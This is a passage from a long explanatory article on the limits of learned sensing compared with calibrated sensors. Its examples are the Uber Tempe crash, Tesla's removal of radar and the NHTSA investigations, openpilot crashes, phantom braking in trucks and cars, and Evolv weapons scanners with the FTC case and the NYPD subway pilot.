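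Physical tests provide better evidence, because the sensors had to detect something. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, sent a standard 2017 XC90 at the speed of the Tempe crash towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across a closed course. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The final report does not give the number of runs, the speed at impact or the lighting on the course. The European safety programme Euro NCAP had also tested a Volvo S90 with the same generation of technology, and the car avoided a crossing adult dummy at speeds up to 37 mph.

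Later tests show that a Volvo with pedestrian braking can still hit someone. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US group funded by insurers, tested pedestrian braking on more recent S90 saloons in daylight. According to IIHS's *2026 Volvo S90*, the car avoided a crossing child dummy at 12 mph, but in the 25 mph test it only reduced the impact speed by 12 mph. The conditions and the braking system differed from those in Tempe, so these results don't show what would have happened there.

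People who reviewed the crash differed in how confident they were that City Safety would have helped. IIHS research chief David Zuby told Claims Journal (2018) that the woman might have survived if the system had been able to intervene. The NTSB similarly concluded in its main text that the system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, went further in a separate statement, writing that Volvo's system had been better able to detect a pedestrian that night. City Safety was off, so nobody knows what it would have detected. Based on the simulation and the track tests, it would probably have reduced the impact speed and could plausibly have prevented the crash.

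This case is a weaker comparison than the one between loops and cameras at traffic signals, because City Safety also had to infer from a camera image that someone was there and so wasn't a simple calibrated sensor. Its advantage was that it only had to warn a driver and brake in an emergency, while Uber's system had to plan and carry out the whole drive. City Safety could also leave difficult cases to the driver, so its record in ordinary cars doesn't show that it could have done the work of Uber's system. But it could have served as a second check, because it had its own sensors and software and would not have relied on Uber's changing classifications.

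### The operator and the company

Uber's last safeguard was the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last look down began six seconds before impact and lasted five seconds.

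An attentive operator would probably have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car slowly towards an officer standing in for her, in similar clothes and under the same lighting. The driver could see the officer from 637 feet away. The NTSB also attributed the crash partly to the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk in front of an approaching car, possibly because methamphetamine had impaired her judgement.

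However, Uber had made the operator's job harder. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator with a tablet, which let it run more cars. The operator no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to the phone.

The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The operator had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. The company had cameras pointed at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash.

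The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* notes that Uber's self-driving group had a technical safety team, but no separate operational safety division and no formal safety plan. Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test self-driving cars with an operator on board, so no state official had reviewed how Uber planned to manage these risks.

The classifier was not solely to blame for the death, since its errors became fatal because Uber had left so much to one operator. But the software was also at fault, because Uber's system had more than five seconds of sensor data on the woman and never predicted that she was crossing the road.

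### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. In the meantime, its internal audit recommended adding an independent system that would brake automatically in common emergencies. When testing resumed, City Safety's collision warning and emergency braking remained on while Uber's system was driving.

Both technical obstacles were solvable. Uber moved its radars to a different frequency, and the two companies agreed on which system would have priority over the brakes in different circumstances. The NTSB judged that these changes restored a layer of protection.

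Uber also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals. Uber removed the one-second delay in stages, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a collision, and let braking build up four times as fast. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera system alerted them and a supervisor if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

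Uber replayed the crash data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that the new version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began to brake early enough to avoid her. The replay shows that the known fault could be corrected, but it is weak evidence about other situations because Uber already knew which case the software had to handle.

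Uber had cited false alarms as the reason for the delay, but reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking after removing it. The same caution applies to this result, because by then the company was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, compared with a maximum of 45 mph in Tempe.

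## Cameras in place of rain sensors and radar in cars

Uber left Volvo's sensors in its test car but switched off the braking that depended on them. Tesla made a more permanent change to the cars it sells by replacing an infrared rain sensor and a radar that measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with cameras and neural networks. Misjudging rain usually just makes the wipers scrape dry glass, but mistakes about the road ahead can be far more serious. A federal investigation of Tesla's camera-only driving system now covers nine crashes and one death.

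### Rain on the windscreen

A conventional rain sensor sits behind the windscreen, near the mirror, and measures how well the outer surface of the glass reflects infrared light. A diode sends a beam into the glass that meets the outer surface at about 45 degrees. The surface reflects all the light that meets it at more than a critical angle, whose sine is the refractive index of the material outside divided by that of the glass. With air outside (1.0) and glass at 1.5, the critical angle is about 42 degrees, so the whole beam reflects back to a detector. With water outside (1.33), it is about 62 degrees, so where a drop sits on the glass, nearly all the light passes into the drop and misses the detector. More water weakens the signal, and the wipers start when the signal has fallen far enough.

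The reflected light is still a proxy for rain. The sensor covers a few square centimetres of glass and responds to anything that touches that patch, so a smear of grease can also let light escape, and a drop that lands elsewhere doesn't register. But the sensor supplies its own light, so the scene outside has little effect on its reading, and a mechanic can test it with a spray bottle.

Tesla had left this sensor out of its cars since late 2016, using instead the forward camera already fitted for driver assistance. That camera focuses on the road far ahead, so drops on the glass in front of it appear as soft blurs, and software has to identify which blurs are water. In 2019 Tesla released a neural network for this task and said it had trained the network on more than a million images.

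Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work at the time, has described some of the mistakes that Tesla's engineers had to correct. The wipers came on in tunnels and when the glass was smudged. A tunnel changes the brightness of the whole picture within a second and fills it with streaks of lamplight, and a smudge blurs the view much as a raindrop does. The engineers collected more pictures of tunnels and smudges, labeled them as dry and retrained the network. This method depends on someone noticing the errors first. Tunnels don't cause the same problem for the infrared sensor, because the amount of daylight hardly affects how its beam reflects off the glass.

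Owners kept complaining, and in 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, apologised for the wipers. The evidence from these complaints and Tesla's own statements shows that the camera system made errors and what kind they were. It doesn't give an error rate, and drivers whose wipers work properly have little reason to write in. An inexpensive test could compare the camera with a rain sensor by fitting both to one car, spraying the windscreen with known amounts of water, and recording how long each took to respond and how often each started the wipers on dry glass in tunnels, low sun and darkness.

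One argument for using the camera is that a car that steers by camera needs a clear view through the patch of glass in front of the lens, and only the camera looks through exactly that patch. In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) excludes ordinary rain and darkness because a car can deal with them using its wipers and headlights. The letter concerns conditions that the car can't clear, such as glare, fog and airborne dust. Radar is much less sensitive to all of these.

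### What radar measures and a camera has to infer

A car's radar sends out radio waves a few millimetres long and receives their echoes. An echo from a vehicle at distance R arrives after a delay of t = 2R/c, where c is the speed of light. At 100 metres the delay is two thirds of a microsecond. Timing such a short interval directly is awkward, so the radar transmits a signal whose frequency rises at a steady, known rate. By the time the echo returns, the outgoing signal has risen in frequency. The difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the delay, and so to the distance.

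The radar measures relative speed using the Doppler effect. If the gap to the vehicle is closing at speed v, the echo's frequency shifts by 2v/λ, where λ is the wavelength. For a typical radar at 77 gigahertz, λ is 3.9 millimetres, and a closing speed of 30 metres per second (67 mph) shifts the frequency by about 15,400 hertz. The radar repeats its sweep many times and compares successive echoes to separate this shift from the effect of distance. Neither calculation depends on what the object is or how wide it is.

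A single camera records the direction to an object but not its distance. A small car nearby and a larger one farther away can produce the same outline, so the software needs other clues, such as the usual width of a car or the point where its tyres meet the road. If a car 1.8 metres wide spans 18 pixels at 100 metres, misjudging that span by one pixel will put the car at about 95 or 106 metres. If the car is 2 metres wide and the software assumes 1.8, the estimate will be 10 percent too short, however sharp the picture is.

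Speed is even harder to estimate, because the software has to infer it from how quickly the car's outline grows. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the car in this example is 97 metres away after a tenth of a second, and its outline has widened by about half a pixel. A network can do much better than this arithmetic suggests, because it can use many clues at once and combine many frames. Its accuracy then depends on how well the training pictures match the road and whether the camera's picture contains those clues.

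Radar has a serious weakness of its own in measuring direction. The radars that carmakers fitted for years could separate objects only if they were a few degrees apart, and at 100 metres two degrees is about the width of a lane. Such a radar can detect stationary metal 100 metres ahead without showing whether it is a stopped lorry, a sign beside the road or a bridge above it. Because roads are lined with stationary metal, designers commonly made cruise-control software discount echoes from anything that wasn't moving. Cars with working radar have therefore driven into stopped vehicles. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, five years ago, when most Teslas on the road still had radar, US regulators began investigating Teslas that had hit parked emergency vehicles.

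### Why Tesla removed the radar

Tesla stopped fitting forward radar in May 2021. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* says that some Tesla engineers had reportedly tried to dissuade Musk, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. Musk argued publicly that when radar and cameras disagree, the software has to choose between them, and that cameras are more precise. In private messages to Electrek's editor, he wrote, "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He conceded that cameras combined with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. The editor replied that it did, and says Musk never addressed this.

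The argument from noise is wrong as a general statement about measurement. If two instruments measure the same distance with independent errors of known typical sizes σ₁ and σ₂, the best weighted average of their readings has a typical error σ given by 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂², which is always smaller than the error of either instrument. A camera that is typically off by 5 metres and a radar that is typically off by half a metre give a combined error just under half a metre, so adding the camera slightly improves on the radar alone.

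The formula assumes that both readings refer to the same object. If the camera shows an open road and the radar detects metal at 100 metres, the software can't simply average the two. It has to determine whether the echo comes from a bridge or from a lorry that the camera has missed, and a radar that measures direction poorly produces many such ambiguous echoes. Musk's argument is strong here. The car brakes for no reason whenever the software treats a false echo as an obstacle, and if the software learns to discount the radar, the sensor contributes little. A higher-resolution radar would produce fewer ambiguous echoes, which is presumably why Musk made an exception for one.

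To find out whether removing radar helped or hurt Tesla's cars overall, a fair test would run the same driving software with and without radar, in clear weather and in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for evidence of this kind, including any validation in reduced visibility from before or after the 2021 change and any comparison between versions.

### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Its supervised versions rely on cameras alone to detect the road ahead. When Tesla moved away from radar, it added a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether this software fails.

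NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. On 18 March 2026 it closed that evaluation and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek describes as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or presses for a recall. The closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine crashes, including one that killed someone and another that caused an injury. The preliminary evaluation covered about 2.4 million cars, and the engineering analysis covers about 3.2 million.

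In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA also learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA (2026), another document from the case, adds six recent incidents that the agency considers potentially related and will analyse.

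The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time, though not necessarily prevented them. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

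NHTSA has raised concerns about an alleged defect but has not concluded that there is one. The nine crashes also don't establish a crash rate. People drive these cars a great many miles, and human drivers also crash in fog and low sun. However, NHTSA believes the count could be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in how it recorded and labelled its data had prevented it from identifying every relevant crash. In July, NHTSA asked for the fleet's monthly mileage in each driving mode, which is needed to calculate how often FSD crashes.

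In one of the 24 requests in the same letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asks Tesla for the maximum distance at which each of the system's sensors can detect an object, the maximum distance at which the system can classify it, and how accurately the system measures relative speed. Tesla must give each figure for clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Figures like these belong on a calibrated sensor's specification sheet. If Tesla doesn't have them, it must supply comparable test data or explain how it expects performance to change.

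NHTSA also asks Tesla for the supporting data, test records and all internal messages related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document the company handed over during the earlier stage. The agency writes that the document appears particularly relevant to design changes in the warning system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

The document is not public. Electrek acknowledges this but argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess from the title, but the document could equally be one engineer's case for keeping the radar, or a collection of incidents that nobody checked against the radar's false alarms. Even if it were a careful internal study, its date and baseline would matter, because a comparison made with the camera software of 2021 would be little evidence of how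 the 2026 software performs.

Tesla was due to reply by 12 August. It asked for more time on eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for those to 23 September. In October 2026 Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way.

### When the camera has to judge its own view

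Timing is the main difficulty for any such warning. At 65 mph a car covers 29 metres each second, and hard braking at 0.7 g takes about 61 metres to stop it. If fog hides a stationary vehicle until it is 60 metres away, the car has to brake at full force the moment the vehicle appears, and alerting the driver at that point is useless. The system therefore has to recognise the fog itself and warn the driver well before any obstacle appears.

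A car that relies on a camera has to detect fog with the same camera that the fog impairs. Some impairments are easy to detect. Direct sun can saturate a block of pixels, and mud on the lens stays still while the road moves past it. Dust or mist is harder to detect because it lowers contrast gradually and can leave an image that looks like an empty road on a dull day. The software has to distinguish an empty road from one it can't see, and in a bad enough image the pixels may be nearly the same in both cases. One cloud of dust can then hide both the car ahead and the evidence that the camera is failing to see it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables two safeguards that were meant to be independent.

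A detector can have a fault signal that doesn't share the weakness of its ordinary signal. For example, a broken wire in a loop detector interrupts the circuit, which no vehicle can do. Radar would similarly help reveal a fault in a camera. If the radar tracks something moving steadily 80 metres ahead while the camera shows a clear road, one of them is wrong, and in fog it is more likely to be the camera. Such disagreement, which Musk regarded as a nuisance, is one of the few ways a car can detect that its camera is impaired.

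A camera can sometimes monitor itself. Two of the traffic-signal cameras tested in Illinois detected dense fog and switched to their fail-safe mode. This is easier at a junction, where the camera always views the same background and can compare today's contrast with yesterday's. A junction also has a harmless fallback. A car on a motorway has neither advantage, and a driver warned at every patch of haze will soon ignore the warnings.

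Tesla's warning system also appears to be a trained model. In its letter, NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how many images Tesla used to train, validate and test each one, how many of these contained fog, glare or dust, and where Tesla set the threshold for a warning. NHTSA also asks for counts of correct warnings, false warnings and misses. If the training set contained few images of dust, the model that checks the camera could be weakest in the same conditions as the model that detects cars. A simple measure of contrast would at least avoid this overlap.

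In 2024, a Tesla update also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether anyone studied the effect on drivers' ability to step in. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether any of them increased missed detections. Moving a single threshold to reduce false detections normally increases misses, and annoyed drivers give a company a steady reason to move it in that direction.

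The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, including a Tesla post claiming that supervised FSD can drive in "whiteout conditions". NHTSA asks whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has. A driver who believes such a post has little reason to take over in fog. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was in conditions it couldn't handle.

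### openpilot and the stopped police car

A second investigation involves cars that were built with the carmaker's own driver assistance and later fitted with another company's. Comma.ai sells a windscreen-mounted device that runs openpilot, open-source software that uses a neural network to interpret images from the device's cameras. Infobae's *Dispositivo de manejo asistido de Comma.ai, bajo investigación* (2026) reports that the device is compatible with more than 325 car models. It can keep the car in its lane and, on some models, control its speed.

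On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation, PE26007, into comma.ai's openpilot, covering about 30,000 devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the agency lists five crashes in which equipped cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of 11. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in several of the crashes, and its early view is that the system "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles".

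One of the fatal crashes happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. A 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car stopped in the left lane with its emergency lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died. According to Infobae, the device was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers.

According to Infobae, comma.ai's website warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair the cruise control, and the system has built-in limits on hard braking. comma.ai's *Safety* page justifies such limits on the grounds that the car must never change its path too quickly for the driver to react. The limits protect people from a sudden swerve or stop caused by a software error, but they also leave openpilot poorly equipped to handle a stationary vehicle at motorway speed. Safety then depends heavily on the driver, whom a camera in the device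 monitors for distraction, and on the car's factory AEB.

Whether AEB still worked in these cars therefore matters, and it depends on the car and the software. comma.ai's *Integration with Stock Features* states that openpilot replaces the factory lane-keeping and, on certain models, the factory cruise control, but "should preserve" other functions, including AEB. On some older Toyotas, however, owners could let openpilot control the speed by unplugging one of the car's control units, which also disabled AEB. For some later Toyotas, the code includes an experimental mode that takes over speed control by stopping the car's own radar unit from transmitting, which could also disable the factory AEB.

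The 2022 RAV4 has such an experimental option, but drivers can switch it on only in versions of openpilot that are not official releases, according to opendbc's compatibility page *toyota rav4 2022*. With an official release, Toyota's own cruise control would probably have been managing the speed, and Toyota would have been partly responsible for a failure to slow for the police car. With modified software, openpilot may have been controlling the speed and the factory AEB may have been off. What the crash shows about learned sensing therefore depends heavily on which software was running. NHTSA still has to establish which hardware and software were active in each of the five cars.

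PE26007 is so far weaker evidence than the Tesla case. The agency has only just begun investigating, some of the cars may have run software that comma.ai neither wrote nor approved, and conventional cruise control also fails to handle stopped vehicles. These crashes will resemble the one in Tempe if openpilot had displaced a working AEB, but if the AEB was on and did nothing, the factory system also failed.

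### Braking when nothing is there

A car could avoid most failures to detect vehicles by braking at every doubtful signal. Two other NHTSA investigations give some idea of the unnecessary braking that would result. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) concerns AEB in heavy trucks built by Daimler Truck North America. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) concerns what Tesla owners call phantom braking, in which a car under cruise control or driver assistance slows sharply on an open road.

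| | Daimler trucks (EA25006) | Tesla cars (PE22002) |
|---|---|---|
| System that braked | AEB | Cruise control and driver assistance, not AEB |
| Model years | 2017–2022 | 2021–2022 |
| Vehicles covered | About 250,000 | 695,000 |
| Vehicles with a report | 347 | About 25,900 |
| Typical loss of speed | 5 mph, according to Daimler | 10–20 mph |
| Reports involving a crash | 24 | 0 |
| Reports alleging an injury | 13 | 0 |
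| Reports involving a death | 1 | 0 |

The report counts in the two columns aren't comparable. Phantom braking in Teslas became a news story, and complaints rose with the coverage, whereas a truck driver may not file a complaint at all. The difference in crashes is more informative. Tesla drivers typically pressed the accelerator to keep going, and NHTSA found that the cars did not lose enough distance to the vehicle behind to cause a collision. A truck that brakes without warning in traffic is a greater danger to the vehicles behind it.

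For the trucks, NHTSA had something close to a controlled comparison. Daimler offered several versions of its own AEB system, Detroit Assurance, and a rival product, Wabco OnGuard, on the same models in the same years. The three Detroit Assurance versions produced claims at similar rates, and OnGuard produced significantly fewer, so the higher rate of false braking was not an unavoidable result of AEB. The agency does not say which sensor or which part of the software was responsible, so the case isn't evidence for or against radar. The figures also leave out crashes that the same systems prevented, which any judgement of whether AEB makes the trucks safer must include. Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trucking press article from November 2026, describes the investigation as still active.

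The drivers' explanations don't establish which sensor was at fault either. Truckers told regulators that shadows from overpasses and guardrails on bends had set off their brakes. A shadow can mislead a camera but not a radar. However, an overpass also returns a strong radar echo, so a driver whose truck brakes beneath one can't tell which sensor was responsible.

Paccar, which makes Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, is recalling more than 6,000 vehicles of the 2027 model year over a fault in which the radar software fails to save its settings correctly. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* explains that the software then uses a default position for the radar, farther to the left than its real one, so the truck may brake for a stationary or slow object in the left lane. By early November Paccar had received eight reports and knew of no injuries, and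 it estimates that only 0.1 percent of the recalled trucks have the fault. The radar in the affected trucks can still measure distance and speed, but it has lost part of its calibration, and a sound physical principle does not protect against errors that result from that loss.

Tesla's phantom braking is more direct evidence about the removal of radar. Complaints to NHTSA began to climb in November 2021, a few months after Tesla made the change, and reached 314 by the following February. Many described braking on sunny days with shadows across the road. NHTSA reports that Tesla's complaint and field data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This counts against Musk's argument, because removing a noisy sensor should have made false braking rarer. However, NHTSA's wording is cautious, and the publicity makes the timing of the complaints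 hard to interpret.

Tesla released two software updates in early 2022 to reduce false braking. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, even though Tesla had not put radar back into these cars. Software may well have fixed most of the problem, although some owners may also have grown used to it and stopped reporting it. NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard to drivers, and noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. Three days later it sent Tesla the letter in which it asked, among other things, whether the updates that reduced false braking in poor visibility had also made the system miss more.

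## AI weapons scanners and metal detectors in schools and the New York subway

School staff can change a weapons scanner's sensitivity and then have to search everyone it flags, so the trade-off between false alarms and missed weapons is easier to see than the similar one in cars. Drivers can't tell whether an update that reduces false braking also makes the car miss more hazards. Hundreds of American schools have installed Evolv Express, a walk-through scanner sold as an AI alternative to the metal detector. In 2024 a federal regulator accused its maker, Evolv Technologies, of misleading customers about how well it worked.

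### A threshold on a signal

A walk-through metal detector relies on the same physics as a vehicle-detecting loop in the road. Metal carried through the frame disturbs a magnetic field, and the alarm sounds if the disturbance exceeds a preset threshold. The size of the disturbance depends on the object's dimensions, metal, orientation and position in the frame, none of which identifies the object. A laptop contains much more metal than a knife and can easily produce a stronger signal.

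Paulter (2003), in *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection*, a standard for the US Justice Department's research institute, sets out how to test these detectors. A machine carries replica weapons through the frame at walking speed, at points from ankle to head height and in several orientations. Testers then repeat the pass that gave the weakest signal 50 times, and the detector has to alarm every time. With the same settings, it may alarm on harmless test items in no more than five of 25 passes.

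*The National Institute of Justice Standards for Hand-Held and Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (Paulter, 2002) explains that the standard tests detectors with replicas of the weapons that are hardest to detect in each size class. The replicas include handguns in three metals and knives in two. The harmless test items are belt buckles, glasses, watches and the metal supports in shoes. They don't include keys, phones or laptops, so a detector can pass the test and still alarm on most school bags.

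A detector that misses 5 percent of the time would still score 50 detections out of 50 in about one test in 13, so a perfect score does not prove that a detector never misses. A school that turns down the sensitivity is also no longer using the detector as the laboratory tested it. But the requirement is public and anyone can repeat the test. GlobalSpec's *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) lists a newer standard, which also includes designs for test objects.

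### A learned judgement about the signal

Express senses metal electromagnetically too. It uses low-frequency fields to detect the size, shape and composition of objects that people carry, according to the *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024). Software then classifies each object as a weapon or not. If it flags a weapon, a tablet shows the guard a picture of the person with a box around the suspect area. People can keep their phones and keys in their pockets and walk through at a normal pace.

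A ceramic knife should therefore pass through either device. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, the regulator's complaint calls Evolv's insistence that Express is not a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction". That is a fair description of the sensor, but it largely leaves out the software. A metal detector applies a threshold to the strength of a signal, and people have to find out what caused it, whereas Express's software is meant to do part of that identification. If guns and keys differ in ways that signal strength alone doesn't capture, a trained classifier could tell them apart better than a threshold.

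It is unclear how much Express's judgements depend on machine learning. Evolv says the product uses it, but Cera and Koppelman report in *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* that the regulator also accused the company of exaggerating the product's reliance on AI. Their article is generally favourable to Evolv, and an investment firm affiliated with the article's publisher stood to gain if Evolv's shares rose.

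### The complaint and the settlement

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced its case on 26 November 2024. It alleged that Evolv had deceptively advertised Express as able to detect all weapons while ignoring harmless belongings. It also challenged claims that Express was faster and more accurate than metal detectors, raised fewer false alarms and cut labour costs by 70 percent.

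The best-known incident in the complaint took place in October 2022 at a high school in Utica, New York. The FTC alleged that a student was stabbed with a seven-inch knife that had reportedly passed through an Express scanner undetected. According to Gizmodo, school officials then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate doubled to 50 percent. Gizmodo also reports the allegation that scanners missed an off-duty police officer's gun but alarmed on a student's lunchbox.

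In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for its Express scanner, meant to catch more knives. It warned customers that the scanner would still miss some knives, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC said this made Express more like an ordinary, cheaper metal detector.

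A second charge concerned a test by the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security that Evolv had advertised as fully independent. In Ferguson's summary, the FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the test and worked with the center to remove negative findings from the report. Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, quotes an unpublished test report according to which Express could not detect every knife at the setting used and detected certain pistols only 92 percent of the time. A detector with that rate would have about a 1.5 percent chance of passing the standard's 50-pass test. But the two tests used different conditions, so this figure is only a guide to how strict the standard is.

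These are still allegations. Evolv neither admits nor denies them, according to the court order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024). The order took effect on 5 December 2024 and did not include a fine. It bars Evolv from making claims about accuracy, false alarms, speed or labour costs unless competent and reliable evidence supports them. Evolv can therefore advertise Express as better than a metal detector only if it has objective tests to prove it.

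The order also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added scanners after more than 45 days of use. Evolv said the affected contracts made up about 4 percent of its recurring revenue.

Evolv disagreed with the allegations and said the FTC had not challenged "the core efficacy" of its products, according to Government Technology's *FTC Slams Weapons-Detection Tech Firm Evolv for Marketing*. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* reports that the company described the dispute as one about past marketing materials. The legal charge was indeed deception, and the order does not require any change to the scanner. But by Ferguson's account, the complaint also challenged how well Express works, alleging that it failed to detect guns and knives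 reliably at average settings.

### 2,749 scans in the subway

The NYPD tried Evolv scanners at New York subway entrances in the summer of 2024. Its policy for the pilot, *Electromagnetic Weapons Detection System* (2024), describes scanners that alerted officers to possible firearms. Officers picked passengers at a fixed interval, such as every tenth, and searched their bags by hand while the scanner checked their bodies. Anyone could refuse and leave the station.

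The department published the results in a four-sentence statement that October, after repeated requests from City & State (2024). It had carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, with 118 false positives and 12 knives recovered. The statement didn't mention guns, and CBS News reported that none were found. Police did not say whether the knives were illegal weapons or permitted tools, according to Stars and Stripes (2024). Some of the knives may have been found in bag searches rather than by the scanner. ABC News noted that police also didn't report how long each screening took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused.

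Finding no guns in the pilot is weak evidence of how well the scanner works, although the Legal Aid Society called the pilot objectively a failure. If one rider in 10,000 carries a gun, a sample of this size would contain no guns about three times in four. Nobody searched the riders who passed without an alarm, so the pilot couldn't measure missed detections. Someone with a gun could also read the sign and use another entrance.

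The false alarms, which came to 4.3 percent of scans, are more informative. An officer needs to know how likely it is that a gun caused an alarm. If a share q of riders carry guns, and the scanner detects a share d of those guns and alarms on a share f of everyone else, the share of alarms caused by guns is dq/(dq + f(1 − q)). The table applies this formula to a million riders, assuming that one in 10,000 is armed. The detection rates are invented because the pilot did not provide one.

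| | Guns found | False alarms | Alarms that mean a gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects 95% of guns, 4.3% false alarms | 95 | about 42,900 | 1 in 450 |
| Detects every gun, 4.3% false alarms | 100 | about 42,900 | 1 in 430 |
| Detects 95% of guns, 0.43% false alarms | 95 | about 4,290 | 1 in 46 |

Perfect detection barely changes the last column, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999,900 people without guns. At New York's false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 46 would be for a gun even if one rider in 1,000 were armed. Officers who have searched hundreds of people over umbrellas and keys will find it hard to take the next alarm seriously. The EFF warns that an officer who does believe a false alarm may hurt an unarmed person.

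This arithmetic applies to any detector, and a metal detector that alarms on more people would do worse. Results from schools also fit it. Cera and Koppelman obtained records from Dorchester County, Maryland, where Express flagged 33,515 of 145,460 scans in seven months. Staff confirmed 123 weapons, including knives and guns, or one for every 272 alarms. The 23 percent alarm rate was more than five times New York's, probably in part because students carried laptops through the scanner, while police searched subway riders' bags separately.

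### What more sensitivity costs

This kind of classifier typically gives each object a score and sounds an alarm if the score is above a chosen threshold. Weapons tend to score higher than harmless items, but the scores overlap. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more weapons but also flags more laptops.

In an invented example, the scores for weapons and for harmless items follow bell curves of the same width. The two classifiers differ only in how far apart the curves are, measured in standard deviations. The first false alarm rate in the table is New York's, and the other two are Utica's before and after the change of setting.

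| False alarms | Weapons missed, curves 2 apart | Weapons missed, curves 3 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 39% | 10% |
| 25% | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.1% |

Changing the sensitivity moves a school up or down within one column. Only a better sensor or classifier moves it to the right. A metal detector's threshold works the same way, so comparing Express with one means measuring how much farther apart its software pushes the curves. The difference may well vary between weapons, since a pistol is a compact piece of metal and a thin knife is easier to confuse with the rings of a binder. IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, told Cera and Koppelman that Express misses certain small guns and knives at low settings and flags binders at high ones.

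A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate at the same setting. If a vendor quotes its best figure for each from different settings, the scanner cannot achieve both at once.

### Is the metal detector any better?

A metal detector also alarms on keys and laptops. Schools manage this by having students empty their pockets and hand over their bags for staff to search, which is slow. The detector itself is fast, since the 2003 standard requires it to handle 50 people a minute, or 3,000 an hour. Evolv has advertised up to 3,600 an hour for Express, nearly ten times a conventional detector's rate. Most of that advantage has to come from letting people keep their belongings on them, and it shrinks with every false alarm.

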